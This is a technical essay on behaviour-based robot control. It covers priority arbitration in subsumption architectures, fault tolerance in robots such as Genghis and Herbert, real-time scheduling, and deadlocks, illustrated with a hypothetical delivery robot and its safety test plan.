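The most direct solution is to give avoidance the highest rank, whatever layer it belongs to. The mobile robot made by the American company Denning did this. Moravec, Kadonoff and colleagues argued in the paper behind that robot, *Arbitration of Multiple Control Strategies for Mobile Robots* (1987), that no single controller could cope with every environment for long. They proposed running several controllers at once under an arbiter, with stored knowledge of the limits within which each works adequately. Those limits serve much the same purpose as applicability conditions. *Sensor-based Distributed Control Scheme for Mobile Robots*, by Dekhil, Sobh and Efros at the University of Utah, describes a central program that picks one command by a preset order. Their collision-avoidance program runs all the time and ranks first.

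Hobby robots follow a similar pattern. Anderson (2007), in *Subsumption for the SR04 and jBot Robots*, reproduces an arbiter from *Mobile Robots*, a textbook by Joseph Jones and Anita Flynn. It has four behaviours: cruising straight ahead, following a light, avoiding obstacles that an infrared sensor detects, and escaping after the bumper hits something. In outline it works like this:

```
if cruise wants control:   command = cruise's command
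if follow wants control:   command = follow's command
if avoid wants control:    command = avoid's command
if escape wants control:   command = escape's command
```

Each line can overwrite the command set by earlier lines, so the last active behaviour in the sequence controls the robot. Escape has the highest priority, followed by avoidance. In an if / else-if list, the first true condition takes effect, so a programmer who converts one form into the other without reversing the order will rank cruising above escaping.

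If the order is right and the sensors work, the guarantee is stronger than Allen's in one respect, because the avoidance command replaces all others for as long as its condition holds, and a badly chosen pull towards the goal cannot outweigh it. But the program must finish its pass before the motors read the result. Anderson quotes Randy Dumse, another robot builder, on what goes wrong otherwise. If an interrupt routine collects the command after the first line, the motors receive "straight ahead" even though the bumper is against a wall. Jones and Flynn avoid this by letting other tasks run only between passes. On a system where that can't be ensured, the arbiter can work out the winner in a temporary variable and copy it to the motors in a single step.

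While avoidance has full control of the wheels, the robot ignores the heading to the goal, so it may turn left around a pillar when the goal lies to the right. Allen's Avoid module takes both obstacles and the goal heading into account. Ranking avoidance first is easier to check, but merging it with the goal heading usually gives a better path.

### Connell's rules for the order

Connell gave up the idea that the order in which behaviours are built should decide their priority, so a behaviour added last could rank anywhere. O'Reilly summarises the attitude to layers in Connell's 1989 thesis on Herbert as "soup" rather than "stratified heap".

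In the 1986 design, a wire from a new layer overrides the wire it joins. *A Robot that Walks* (Brooks, 1989) added a connection called defaulting, in which the original wire has priority and the new signal gets through only when the original carries no signal. Creak's notes show the same device in Connell's controller for a robot arm, where a node marked S gives priority to the joining wire and a node marked D gives it to the original.

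Brooks later added a force-balancing module to his six-legged robot, ranked between two older modules: one that lifts a leg to take a step and one that pushes the leg down whenever it is up. The new module measures the force on the leg and raises the leg slightly if the force is too high, as happens when the foot lands on a stone. It joins the lifting module's wire through a defaulting connection, so it gives way to a step but overrides the downward push. On a flat course with one obstacle 5 centimetres high, the standard deviation of the pitch sensor's readings fell from 3.592 to 2.325. Brooks gives only one figure for each version, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

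Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone reached a similar view after designing their own subsumption controller. In 1991 they wrote, in a passage that Gat quotes, that calling one behaviour more high-level than another is "sometimes completely artificial" and that the low level should sometimes override the high. Gat takes this as a rejection of subsumption's central mechanism. It is a fair criticism of a rule that later layers always win, but much weaker as a criticism of fixed priorities in general, since a defaulting connection or a ranked list lets an old behaviour win just as easily as a new one.

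If age does not settle the order, the designer needs other reasons for it. Connell offered three.

Because priorities are fixed, specific behaviours outrank general ones. Suppose a general behaviour applies whenever condition g is true, and a specific one applies only when both g and h are true. If the general behaviour ranks higher, it takes control every time the specific one applies, so the specific one never runs. For example, "drive slowly near a doorway" has to rank above "drive to the goal", because the robot may be driving to its goal whenever it is near a doorway.

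**Later steps of a task outrank earlier ones.** In Creak's rubbish robot, "Carrying an object: go to the basket" (behaviour 7) outranks "small object seen: move towards it" (behaviour 4), so a robot with a wrapper in its gripper ignores the next wrapper it sees. If the ranks were reversed, it would visit one wrapper after another and might never reach the basket. The rule also lets the robot skip steps. If somebody puts a wrapper into its gripper, it goes straight to the basket.

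**Immediate reactions outrank fixed sequences.** Once triggered, a fixed sequence runs on timers. The usual example is the response to a bump, in which the robot reverses and turns for set times, then drives forwards. Something may appear behind the robot while it reverses, so a reaction to current sensor readings should be able to interrupt the sequence.

Builders often do the opposite. Anderson calls such sequences "ballistic", a term from Jones, and reports that they usually get the highest priority because they have to run to completion. If another behaviour takes control of the wheels for half a second, the sequence's timers keep running, and the robot may start its turn while it is still touching the table leg. Anderson also describes a solution in which the arbiter publishes the name of the winning behaviour, and a sequence that has lost aborts instead of resuming halfway through.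 With that provision, Connell's ranking works and is safer, because the robot never drives on a timer alone while a sensor is detecting danger. Without it, a designer has to either let other behaviours interrupt an escape or let the escape run without responding to sensors. Jones advises using ballistic behaviours sparingly.

### A snail with five behaviours

Connell illustrated his ordering with a coastal snail that feeds on algae on rocks near the waterline. Five simple behaviours, each with a fixed rank, bring it from the sea floor to its feeding place. Written as a list with the highest priority first, they are roughly:

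```
STOP     if the surface is dry:                            stay put
DARKER   else if out of the water, and one side is darker: crawl to the dark
BRIGHT   else if upside down, and one side is brighter:    crawl to the light
DARK     else if one side is darker:                       crawl to the dark
UP       else if the surface slopes:                       crawl upwards
```

The snail has no map and no plan, and its route comes from the shape of the rocks:

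| Where the snail is | Winner | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| On the sandy sea floor, near darker rocks | DARK | Crawls to the rocks |
| On an evenly lit rock face | UP | Climbs |
| At the mouth of a dark notch in the rock | DARK | Crawls in |
| At the back of the notch, where all is equally dark | UP | Climbs the back wall to the ceiling |
| Upside down on the ceiling of the notch | BRIGHT | Crawls out towards the light |
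| Back on the rock face | UP | Climbs past the waterline |
| On wet rock above the water, beside a crevice | DARKER | Crawls into the crevice |
| On dry rock | STOP | Stays put |

BRIGHT has to outrank DARK, or the snail would never leave the notch. Both behaviours apply when there is a difference in light, but BRIGHT also requires the snail to be upside down. If DARK ranked higher, it would send the snail back into the notch every time the snail reached the ceiling.

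DARKER gives the same command as DARK but ranks above BRIGHT. Without it, a snail hanging upside down in a crevice above the waterline would crawl out into the sun. The designer could get the same result by dropping DARKER and adding "under water" to BRIGHT's condition. With a separate DARKER, a builder doesn't have to change the finished BRIGHT behaviour. The longer condition shortens the list of behaviours, but BRIGHT must then check for water.

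### What suppression alone can express

A wiring diagram with many suppression nodes can look more flexible than a list like the snail's. For a single motor, it is not. Write A ▷ B for a node at which A suppresses B, so that A's command gets through if A is sending one and B's gets through otherwise. A designer can connect three behaviours in either of these ways without changing their left-to-right order:

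> (A ▷ B) ▷ C
>
> A ▷ (B ▷ C)

In the upper network, A suppresses B and the result suppresses C. In the lower one, B suppresses C and A suppresses the result. The two networks behave identically, ranking A over B over C. Both deliver A's command if A is sending, B's if A is silent and B is sending, and whatever C sends if A and B are both silent.

The brackets make no difference in larger networks either, because a designer can regroup them three signals at a time into a plain list. Five behaviours can be put in 120 orders, and each order can be bracketed in 14 ways, but the resulting 1,680 networks produce only 120 different controllers. Defaulting connections add no others, since a defaulting connection is the same node with the winner and the loser exchanged. If a behaviour feeds the network at two places, only its higher position counts.

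The result holds if the suppressions end promptly and no module alters the signals on the way. It does not apply to Allen's Avoid module, which adds a heading to a force and so produces a command that neither input contained. The result also applies to only one motor at a time. O'Reilly shows designs with a separate arbiter for each actuator, where the wheels may follow one priority order and the gripper another.

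Inhibition can do something that no fixed order can. Suppose B suppresses C, and A inhibits B without sending a command of its own:

| A | B | C | Command that reaches the motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| silent | sending | sending | B |
| sending | sending | sending | C |

No single ranking produces both rows, because B must rank above C in the upper row, but C must win in the lower row while B is still sending. In effect, A has reversed the order of B and C.

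Brooks used this on the six-legged robot. When the body pitched steeply, the legs at the lower end carried more weight. The force-balancing module responded by raising them, which made the body sag and pitch further. He added modules that detected a steep pitch and inhibited force balancing on the affected legs, leaving the wire free for the older command that pushed a leg down. The standard deviation of the pitch readings fell again, from 2.325 to 1.921.

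A designer can keep a fixed order and get the same effect by moving the inhibition into the applicability condition. B's condition c_B becomes "c_B and not c_A". O'Reilly reports that Connell did this on Herbert, where every connecting node was a suppression and each module tested for itself whether it applied. The diagram then shows the whole order, but B has to test for A's circumstances itself. O'Reilly also quotes Jones's opinion that a designer who divides the problem well can almost always make a fixed order work. That is plausible because a condition can include so much, but the conditions may still be hard to write. O'Reilly lists the difficulty of deciding priorities in larger designs among subsumption's practical weaknesses.

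### Checking what can block a stop

Inhibition, timers and separate wires all mean that a builder cannot read off from a ranked list whether the robot will stop. A more reliable check starts at the motor and works backwards:

1. Take one motor at a time and write down the command that stops it safely. For a wheel this is usually zero speed. A two-wheeled robot that balances would fall over at zero speed, so its safe command is to hold its position.
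2. Find the behaviour that sends this command, and follow the signal along the wires or through the code to the motor.
3. List everything on the way that can replace, delay or discard the signal. This includes higher-ranked behaviours, inhibiting wires, timed sequences, and switches that turn behaviours off.
4. Beside each item, write when it blocks the signal and the longest time the block can last.
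5. Decide whether the robot is safe during each block. If it is not, change the ranking, narrow the blocking condition, or give the stop its own wire.

Published designs rank behaviours quite differently. Marcantonio's 1993 patent, *Control arbitration system for a mobile robot vehicle*, assigned to Siemens, ranks an abort command first, a joystick second and object avoidance third. A mode can act only when all the modes ranked above it are inactive. Anderson's two robots, SR04 and jBot, each select a winning behaviour 20 times a second.

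| Robot and movement | Protective behaviour | What can block it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen, driving forwards | Collide's halt | No behaviour in the three layers | The signal has no effect before a movement starts |
| Allen, turning | None | – | – |
| SR04, both wheels | Backing away after a bump | A program setting that makes the arbiter ignore chosen behaviours | For as long as the setting is on |
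| jBot, both wheels | Avoiding obstacles by sonar | The user's controls, radio control, the escape sequence, rotating to scan | Whenever any of them asks for control |
| Marcantonio's vehicle | Object avoidance | The abort command, the joystick | Whenever either is active |

The bump behaviour ranks first on SR04, but it can still be disabled, because the arbiter removes every behaviour marked in the setting before it picks a winner. Both of Anderson's robots also have a switch that turns the arbiter off, after which no behaviour can send a new command to the motors. jBot's "stop" behaviour ranks last and acts only when no other behaviour requests control of the wheels, so it does not protect against collisions.

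An entry in the table is not necessarily a mistake. An operator with a joystick can rescue a vehicle whose sonar keeps reporting an obstacle that isn't there, but can also drive it into a wall. The designer has to weigh how likely and how serious each case is. One compromise is to let the joystick override avoidance only at very low speed.

The delivery robot also needs an exception. A cheap range sensor cannot tell a person from the charger, so the stop behaviour would halt the robot half a metre short every time it tried to dock. Suppose the builder lets the docking behaviour inhibit the stop whenever the charger's infrared beacon is within a metre, with a time constant of 20 seconds. The entry for the wheels then reads "docking; beacon within 1 metre, and up to 20 seconds afterwards". The written entry makes it easy to see that somebody may step between the robot and the charger while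 the stop is disabled, and that the robot may even leave the charger before the stop is restored. At higher speeds, even a one-second delay can matter, as in the 2018 crash in Arizona, where the software of Uber's test car held back emergency braking for a second and the car killed a pedestrian. The builder can shorten the inhibition to a fraction of a second, limit docking to a few centimetres a second, and keep a bumper switch connected that docking can inhibit only once the charging contacts meet.

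If a robot switches between several rankings, its builder has to check each one separately. jBot can switch rankings because its arbiter reads the order from a list that the program can replace when the task changes. The builder also has to repeat the check after adding a layer, even if the earlier modules are unchanged, because a new layer can block the halt wire without altering the module that sends the halt.

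## Testing what survives when a part fails

Tracing the stop command back from the motor shows what can block it when every part works as designed, but not what happens when a sonar fails, a program crashes or a motor stalls. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks requires a robot to carry on with its remaining sensors when some fail, and ideally to keep working when part of its processor is faulty. He proposes layering as part of the solution.

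### The argument and its premises

Brooks's argument runs as follows:

1. The builder debugs each lower layer thoroughly and never alters it again.
2. The lower layers keep running after the builder adds higher ones.
3. A higher layer can take control only by actively sending signals.
4. Therefore, if a higher layer produces nothing in time, the lower layers drive the robot again, at a lower level of competence.

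If Pathplan crashed on Allen, its headings would no longer replace Wander's random ones. The robot would stop pursuing its goal and wander, still steering around chairs. If Wander and Avoid also crashed, Runaway would still move the robot away from anyone who came close. In a sense-plan-act robot, a crash in any stage can leave the motors without new commands.

Adding a new layer can change the conditions an older layer works in, even when the older layer's code stays the same. Running alone, level 0 kept the robot Allen in a large empty space. Later layers took Allen into tighter places, where the fleeing behaviour had to handle situations that would rarely have arisen with level 0 alone. A builder should therefore repeat an old layer's tests in the places where a new layer takes the robot.

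How quickly a silent layer loses control depends on how it took control. With Brooks's original suppressions, the lower layers could wait up to 20 seconds. With Connell's repeated messages, they wait less than a tenth of a second. If a central program reads flags instead, they may wait for ever, because a behaviour that crashes with its flag set still appears to want control, and the program keeps passing on its last command. The builder can prevent this by giving every command an expiry time. Let t_i be the time of behaviour i's latest message, and let T be slightly longer than the normal interval between messages:

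> At time t, ignore behaviour i unless t − t_i < T.

### Genghis with its newest layers switched off

The clearest evidence for the argument comes from Genghis, the six-legged robot with the force-balancing layer. In *A Robot that Walks*, Brooks describes its controller, a network of 57 small state machines. A builder can deactivate the later machines and run the robot on the earlier ones alone.

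Each leg has one motor that swings it back and forth and another that lifts it. A single machine adds up how far the six legs have swung forward, counting backward swings as negative, and nudges the legs to bring the sum to zero. Whenever a leg is up, another machine swings it forward and blocks the nudge to that leg. So if one leg swings forward 25 degrees, the other five each move back 5 degrees, which pushes the body forward. A reflex then puts the raised leg down. Another machine triggers the lifts, either three legs at a time every 1.2 seconds or one at a time every 0.4 seconds.

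Brooks counts 32 machines for simple walking and 57 for the whole network. The other totals below come from adding up the machines he lists at each stage.

| Machines running | Newest part | What the robot can do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Position control for each leg | Stand up |
| 32 | Simple walking | Walk, but pitch and roll heavily over obstacles |
| 44 | Force balancing | Walk more steadily on rough ground |
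| 50 | Leg lifting | Lift a leg higher after it has met resistance |
| 52 | Whiskers | Lift a front leg higher before it hits an obstacle |
| 54 | Pitch stabilisation | Sag less when the body pitches steeply |
| 56 | Prowling | Stand still until something moves nearby, then walk a little |
| 57 | Steering | Follow a slow-walking person |

The measurements on the 5-centimetre obstacle also show how performance falls when layers are removed. With simple walking alone, the robot pitched 87 per cent more than it did with force balancing and pitch stabilisation added, but it still walked. The standard deviation of the roll readings was 0.458 with both additions, 0.451 with force balancing only and 0.624 with neither, so pitch stabilisation made almost no difference to roll. Each figure covers 12 seconds.

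These results support the argument for orderly removal of layers, newest first. Brooks reports no trial in which a machine failed while the robot was walking, but we can work out from the wiring what some failures would do.

The steering machine turns Genghis by writing a number into a register, a small store, in an older machine, which shortens the backswing of the legs on one side. The number returns to its normal value on every stepping cycle, so the steering machine has to keep rewriting it. If the steering machine failed, Genghis would soon walk straight. Without the reset, the older machine would keep using the last number and the robot would keep turning.

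Prowling keeps Genghis still by inhibiting the signals that lift the legs. If the machine that sends this inhibition failed, the robot would walk off even with nobody near it. The older layer would have taken over as predicted, but falling back on an older behaviour is safe only if that behaviour is safe at that moment. If the infrared machine in the same layer failed instead, Genghis would never detect movement and would stay where it was.

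### Animals with parts of the brain removed

Experiments on animals have gone further than those on Genghis. *Layered Control Architectures in Robots and Vertebrates* (Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney, 1999) reviews what cats and rats can do after surgeons remove progressively more of the brain. Without its cerebral cortex, an animal still searches for food, eats enough to maintain its weight, shivers when cold, and fights or escapes when attacked, though it does these things clumsily and often at the wrong time. After losing most of the forebrain, it no longer produces complete behaviours, but it can still stand, walk, groom and eat. With only the hindbrain and spinal cord left, it can't stand or walk unaided, but it can still make most of the component movements.

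In 1884 the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson proposed that damage to a higher centre returns control to the next one down, which is very close to Brooks's argument. Surgically removing a centre tests the same kind of fault as switching off Genghis's layers, because the missing centre sends no signals. An epileptic seizure that starts in the motor cortex is a different kind of fault, because the cortex sends strong, disordered signals that make the muscles jerk even though the lower centres are healthy.

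Prescott and colleagues point out that evolution has substantially reorganised older parts of the brain, whereas Brooks finalises each layer before adding the next. So the survival of lower functions in a damaged brain is evidence for layering, but not for leaving old layers unchanged.

### When a faulty layer keeps sending

A robot layer can fail by sending wrong signals instead of none, as the cortex does in a seizure. If a force sensor on Genghis stuck at a high reading, the force-balancing layer could keep lifting a healthy leg and suppressing the older reflex that puts it down. The reflex would still run, but its commands would not reach the motor.

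The damage a wrong command can do depends on the priority of the behaviour that issues it. If goal-seeking, the delivery robot's lowest-ranked behaviour, has a bad map, it can only send the robot to the wrong room, whereas a faulty stop behaviour can override everything else.

In Allen's heading wires, the newest layer overrides the older ones, so the least-tested code can do the most harm. Only Avoid and the separate halt signal limit the damage. A priority list with the safety behaviour first limits the effects of faults in every behaviour below it, whatever order the builder added them in. But a false alarm from the top behaviour stops the whole robot, so that behaviour should be simple and have a reliable sensor.

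A builder can also make a behaviour stop sending commands when it detects that they aren't working. Gat recommends designing control programs to "fail cognizantly", meaning that they detect their own failures even though they can't avoid all of them. Suppose the goal-seeking behaviour checks whether the robot has come at least 10 centimetres closer to its goal in the past 20 seconds. If it hasn't, the behaviour makes its own applicability condition false for a minute, so that a lower-ranked behaviour can take over. This works only if the fault doesn't also affect the check. A robot that measures progress by counting wheel turns will record progress even when its wheels are slipping.

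Heckel and Youngblood argue in *Failure Detection and Dynamic Extensions for Behavior-Based Subsumption* that reactive controllers are even more prone to some kinds of failure than controllers with planners, because they don't adapt to change. A small failure can make the whole controller behave incorrectly, so Heckel and Youngblood propose additions to subsumption to deal with such failures.

### Parts that every layer shares

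Allen's Runaway, Avoid and Collide modules all depend on the same sonar map, so if the sonars miss a smooth wall, all three treat the space as empty. If a sensor misses an obstacle once in 100 encounters, any number of behaviours that share it would all miss the obstacle once in 100, whereas three behaviours with independent sensors would all miss it only once in a million.

Sensors are independent only if they fail for different reasons, which is hard to arrange on a small robot. Genghis measures the force on each leg from a signal inside that leg's motor unit, so a fault in the unit can both disable the motor and falsify the reading that might have revealed the problem. Genghis also runs its 57 machines on four processors, so losing one would stop about 14 machines on average, possibly in several layers at once. In 1986 Brooks had suggested giving each new layer its own processor. A processor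 failure would then stop one layer and leave the older ones running, which is the case his argument covers.

In *Robust Agent Control of an Autonomous Robot with Many Sensors and Actuators*, an MIT thesis supervised by Brooks, Ferrell treats hardware failure as a problem that needs its own programs. The thesis is about a six-legged robot called Hannibal, which weighed about 2.7 kilograms and had 19 powered joints, more than 100 sensors and eight onboard computers. Its controller followed the subsumption approach and consisted of about 1,500 simple processes.

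Ferrell sees both a benefit and a risk in Hannibal's large number of sensors and motors, since every extra part is one more that can fail. Some of the robot's processes monitored the sensors for faults, and others reduced the effect of a fault or brought a repaired part back into use. Ferrell put them in the lowest layer, along with the processes that drive the motors, so the walking layers above could benefit from the corrections. In experiments, the robot tolerated many kinds of hardware failure.

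Ferrell writes that no other autonomous robot known at the time could tolerate a sensor or actuator failure. The thesis discusses Genghis in detail, so layering alone evidently had not met Brooks's 1986 requirement. Hannibal came much closer because Ferrell added processes to detect faults.

### Priority does not guarantee processor time

The lower layers can keep running only if they get processor time. Hauert (2011), in *Real-time behavior-based control*, gives the example of a robot with one processor, a route planner and a high-priority avoidance behaviour. If the planner uses all the processor's time, the avoidance behaviour does not run when it should, and the robot may crash. The arbiter cannot give the avoidance command priority until the behaviour has computed it.

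Hauert describes a remedy that moves urgent behaviours out of the ordinary Linux operating system and into a scheduler that runs them at fixed times. Heavier programs use whatever processor time is left. In a test, a wheeled robot followed an orange cone down a hallway while avoiding obstacles, and it met its deadlines even while a demanding mapping program was running. Balch and Forbes, in *Dynamic Scheduling for Obstacle Avoidance in Mobile Robots*, found that "best effort" scheduling, which does not guarantee deadlines, performed better than a fixed order or taking turns. They nevertheless conclude that safety requires guaranteed scheduling.

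Haigh, Musliner and Ghosh (2000), in *RT-MLab*, show how to check the timing before the robot moves. If an obstacle check runs once every p seconds, the robot may take up to 2p seconds to react. An obstacle can appear just after a check at the start of one period, and the next check may not come until the end of the following period. For a robot with speed v that brakes at a rate b, the distance d at which it can detect an obstacle must satisfy:

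> d ≥ 2pv + v²/(2b)

Suppose the delivery robot detects people at 0.5 metres and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, it can safely drive at about 0.8 metres per second. If a busy processor lengthens the interval to 0.5 seconds, the safe speed falls to about 0.4 metres per second. The formula applies only if the person is standing still, so a robot among moving people has to go more slowly.

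A processor can also miss deadlines when it has time to spare. In an example from Haigh and colleagues, task A needs 2 milliseconds in every 5, and task B needs 3.25 milliseconds in every 7. Together they need only 86.4 per cent of the processor's time. They write that no schedule can meet both deadlines, but this is only true if the tasks have a fixed order of priority:

```
time (ms)           0   1   2   3   4   5   6   7
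A ranked first      AAAAAAAABBBBBBBBBBBBAAAAAAAA     B is unfinished at 7
B ranked first      BBBBBBBBBBBBBAAAAAAAA            A finishes at 5.25, due at 5
earliest deadline   AAAAAAAABBBBBBBBBBBBBAAAAAAAA    both are on time
```

Both rankings fail, but the processor can finish both tasks on time if it always runs the one with the earliest deadline. At 5 milliseconds it keeps running B, because B is due at 7 and the next run of A is not due until 10. A builder who must keep a fixed order can choose periods that are multiples of one another, which makes the tasks easier to schedule.

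RT-MLab is a tool that checks whether a set of behaviours can meet its deadlines on a given robot. For an exploring robot that hides when it detects an enemy robot, the tool rejected a design with 52 program units. It accepted one with 39 after the designers replaced two behaviours with less computationally demanding ones. In the accepted design, the robot drove to stored coordinates instead of looking for its home base, so it relied on the base not moving.

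A good schedule can still fail when tasks share data. In 1997 the computer on the Mars Pathfinder lander kept restarting because an urgent task was waiting for data that a low-priority task had locked, and medium-priority tasks kept the low-priority one from finishing.

### A test plan for the delivery robot

A builder can test for each of these faults by silencing a behaviour, making it send wrong commands, and delaying it. The robot should be driving at the time, because a controller that starts up safely without a behaviour may still fail when it loses that behaviour halfway through a movement. A soft dummy takes the place of a person. The table gives the results to expect from the delivery robot's three-line list:

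| Behaviour, by priority | Silence it | Make it send one wrong command constantly | Delay it by 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop for people | Hits the dummy | If the command is "stop", never moves again, even to charge; if "forward", hits the dummy | Travels 0.8 metres further at 0.8 metres a second, and hits the dummy |
| 2. Drive to the charger | Works until the battery is flat | Never reaches its goal, but stops for the dummy | Shows almost no change |
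| 3. Drive to the goal | Stands still until it needs to charge | Goes to the wrong place, but stops for the dummy and recharges | Weaves along its route, but stops for the dummy and recharges |

A result that differs from the table can reveal a connection between behaviours that the ranked list doesn't show. For example, if silencing the charging behaviour makes the robot stop later for the dummy, the charging and stopping behaviours share something, perhaps a variable or a program that reads the sensors.

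The robot hits the dummy only in the top row, where neither layering nor ranking helps. One improvement is to let the wheels turn only while the stop behaviour keeps sending an "all clear" signal. The robot then stops if the signal is missing, or if it is late and old signals expire. But the goal-seeking behaviour can no longer move the robot alone, so the layers lose some independence. A false "all clear" would still let the wheels turn, so the robot also needs a bumper switch that cuts the motor power directly.

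The builder should then unplug each shared sensor, freeze its reading, and run a dummy program that keeps the processor busy. Three faults in each of three behaviours require nine single tests and 27 tests of pairs. For Genghis's 57 machines, the same plan requires 171 single tests and 14,364 tests of pairs. Testing every combination is impractical for a large controller, so its builder has to choose the combinations of faults that could hurt somebody or that have a common cause.

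### Herbert and the complete task

Surviving a fault is different from finishing a job, and people disagree about how well Herbert did its job. In *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*, Connell (1989) describes Herbert as "a working autonomous mobile robot" whose only goal was to collect and return empty soda cans. It operated in an ordinary office with people moving about. More than 40 behaviours ran on 24 loosely connected processors. Herbert located cans with a laser rangefinder, picked them up with an arm, and found its way home with a compass and proximity sensors.

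Gat calls Herbert "very unreliable" and says there is no record of it ever retrieving a can flawlessly from start to finish. Gat, who had developed a rival architecture, contrasts Herbert with two robots, Tooth and Rocky III, which ran dozens of trials without failing. But Gat also calls Herbert's abilities impressive and concedes that it was much more ambitious than the other two.

Both descriptions of Herbert can be true. To retrieve a can, a robot has to find it, approach it, pick it up, carry it home and put it down. If each of these five steps works four times out of five, and failures are independent, the robot completes all five in only about a third of its runs (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). To complete nine runs out of ten, it needs each step to work about 98 per cent of the time. A robot can therefore demonstrate each step convincingly and still fail to bring back a can in most runs.

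"Flawlessly" is also a strict standard. A robot that drops a can, finds it again and brings it home has made a mistake but completed the task, and layered control should be good at this kind of recovery. A fairer measure would be how many cans the robot delivered out of those it attempted, with a note of each time somebody had to help.

Herbert was well placed to survive the loss of one of its many processors, since each ran only about two behaviours on average. But if the lost processor ran the behaviour that closes the gripper, the robot could no longer collect cans, though it could still drive around the office without hitting anyone.

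## Recognising conflicts that a fixed order cannot settle

A robot can get stuck even when no part of it has broken. Brooks wanted robots to do something sensible when their surroundings changed rather than "sit in shock", but his robot Allen sometimes stopped in front of a wall and stayed there.

### Standing still in front of a wall

In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks reports that Allen usually got stuck in this way if a sonar error had put its goal behind a wall. The robot still had a goal, and all its modules were running.

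Close to the wall, the pull of the goal and the push from the wall nearly cancel, and Avoid does not respond to a sum that small. Suppose the pull is 3 and the push is 1/d², with d in metres. The 1985 thresholds are 1 for Avoid and 3 for Runaway. The sum falls to 1 when the push reaches 2, at 71 centimetres from the wall. Runaway responds only when the push exceeds 3, at 58 centimetres. A robot standing 71 centimetres from the wall therefore gets no command from either module. This is a deadlock, a state in which the behaviours cancel or block one another and the robot makes no progress.

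Strictly ranking goal-seeking and avoidance would not help. If goal-seeking ranks first, the robot hits the wall, and if avoidance ranks first, it never gets past. The robot needs to go round the wall or give up the goal, but a ranking only determines which of the behaviours' existing commands it follows.

The delivery robot's three-line list has a similar weakness. Somebody leaves a pallet in the corridor, and the robot stops half a metre away because its range sensor cannot tell a pallet from a person. A person would soon walk on and make the stopping condition false, but the pallet stays, so the condition remains true and the robot remains stopped.

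Allen escaped because its idleness triggered the Whenlook module, which had no information about walls or forces and responded only to the idleness. The new search could replace the impossible goal with a reachable one.

### Loops and the lack of progress

Raising the pull from 3 to 5 turns the deadlock into a loop. Avoid now drives the robot forwards until the push reaches 4, at 50 centimetres, well inside the range where Runaway reacts. If the wiring uses Connell's short messages, Runaway backs the robot away as soon as Avoid stops sending messages. That movement prompts Pathplan to send a new heading, and Avoid drives the robot forwards again. Whenlook may never react, because the robot is never idle for long enough.

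This fault is a slower version of the rapid switching that two thresholds can cure, but here a wider gap between the thresholds would only make each lap longer. In a deep alcove a lap may take a minute, so someone watching for a few seconds would think the robot was working normally.

Connell's remedy was to add a behaviour that watches only for lack of progress. Such a behaviour does not need to identify which other behaviours are in conflict, so it can deal with combinations that the designer never thought of. It does need a good measure of progress. Idle time misses loops. Comparing the robot's distance from the goal with its distance 20 seconds ago can miss them too, because a robot that shuttles between 3.0 and 3.4 metres from its goal is often closer than it was. A safer measure is the smallest distance the robot has reached since it received the goal. Call this D_best. Then:

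> progress has stopped if D_best(t − T) − D_best(t) < δ

With T set to 60 seconds and δ to 10 centimetres, the shuttling robot triggers the test after about a minute, because D_best stays at 3.0 metres however much the robot moves.

The choice of T is a compromise. A robot at the middle of a 20-metre partition, with its goal 3 metres beyond the partition, has to drive about 20 metres before it is closer to the goal than when it started. At half a metre a second, that takes 40 seconds. With T set to 20 seconds, the watching behaviour will interrupt a good detour, while with T set to five minutes, the robot will waste five minutes in every real trap.

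Once the test has triggered, the robot has to do something different. A few seconds of random driving will get it out of a shallow recess. For a deeper one, it can follow the wall until it is closer to the goal than when it first met the wall, which requires storing one distance. It can also abandon the goal, as Allen did.

The watching behaviour should rank above goal-seeking but below the stop for people. If it ranked above the stop, a robot that had waited a minute for a crowd to clear would drive into the crowd. But with this ranking, the delivery robot remains stuck at the pallet, because the stop outranks the escape. The designer can solve this by making the stop forbid only movement towards the obstacle. Allen's halt signal worked roughly this way, since it interrupted forward driving but left the robot free to turn.

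### No exchange rate between purposes

One of Brooks's examples of conflicting goals is a robot that tries to reach a place in the least time while saving power. If speed always ranks first, the robot drives at full speed, and if saving power does, it moves very slowly or not at all. A sensible speed lies somewhere in between and depends on how much energy it is worth using to save a minute.

Under a fixed order, no gain for a lower-ranked behaviour can outweigh even the smallest demand of a higher-ranked one. Brooks saw layering as an advantage because the robot can pursue all its goals for a while and use the results to decide between them. But a suppression node receives only commands, with no information about how much is at stake for each goal, so it cannot weigh one goal against another.

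The symptom of such a conflict is that the robot abandons a nearly finished job for little gain. Suppose the delivery robot's battery is at 19 per cent, just under its threshold of 20. The goal is 1 metre ahead and the charger is 60 metres behind. The robot uses 0.02 per cent of its charge per metre, drives at 0.8 metres a second, and takes an hour to recharge.

| | Charge first, as the list requires | Deliver first |
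|---|---|---|
| Distance driven before the delivery | 121 m | 1 m |
| Time until the delivery | About 1 hour 3 minutes | About 1 second |
| Battery on reaching the charger | 17.80% | 17.76% |

Under the list, somebody waits an hour for a parcel to save 0.04 per cent of a charge. Lowering the threshold to 10 per cent would cause the same delay at 9 per cent and make the robot more likely to run flat on a long trip.

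A better condition compares the charge with what the job needs. Let b be the battery level, e the charge used per metre, g the distance to the goal, h the distance from the goal to the charger, and m a reserve. The robot should recharge first if:

> b < e(g + h) + m

With a reserve of 5 per cent, the short trip needs 6.24 per cent, so the robot delivers the parcel. A trip to a goal 500 metres away and 400 metres from the charger needs 23 per cent, so a robot with 22 per cent would recharge first, even though it is above the old threshold. The order of the behaviours does not change, but the recharging behaviour now needs the goal and the distances as inputs, which ties it to the goal-seeking layer.

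This works because the designer wants to rule out a flat battery altogether. Speed and energy are harder, since the robot can always trade a little of one for a little of the other. To let a lower-ranked behaviour win whenever its gain is large enough, the designer has to write that gain into the higher one's applicability condition. Three behaviours make three pairs to compare, and 40, about as many as Herbert had, make 780. With that many, the conditions determine nearly every choice, and a rule that allows compromise would be simpler.

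For safety, however, it can be an advantage that a fixed order cannot weigh one goal against another. Suppose a designer instead scores a late parcel as a loss of 1 and a collision with a person as a loss of 1,000. A manoeuvre with a 1 in 2,000 chance of a collision then has an expected loss of only 0.5, so the robot would take the risk to avoid being late. A fixed order prevents this whenever the stopping condition is true. But the designer still has to decide how strong the evidence of a person must be before the condition becomes true. Setting that sensor threshold involves a trade between safety and progress, because a robot that stopped for every 1 in 2,000 chance of a collision would hardly move.

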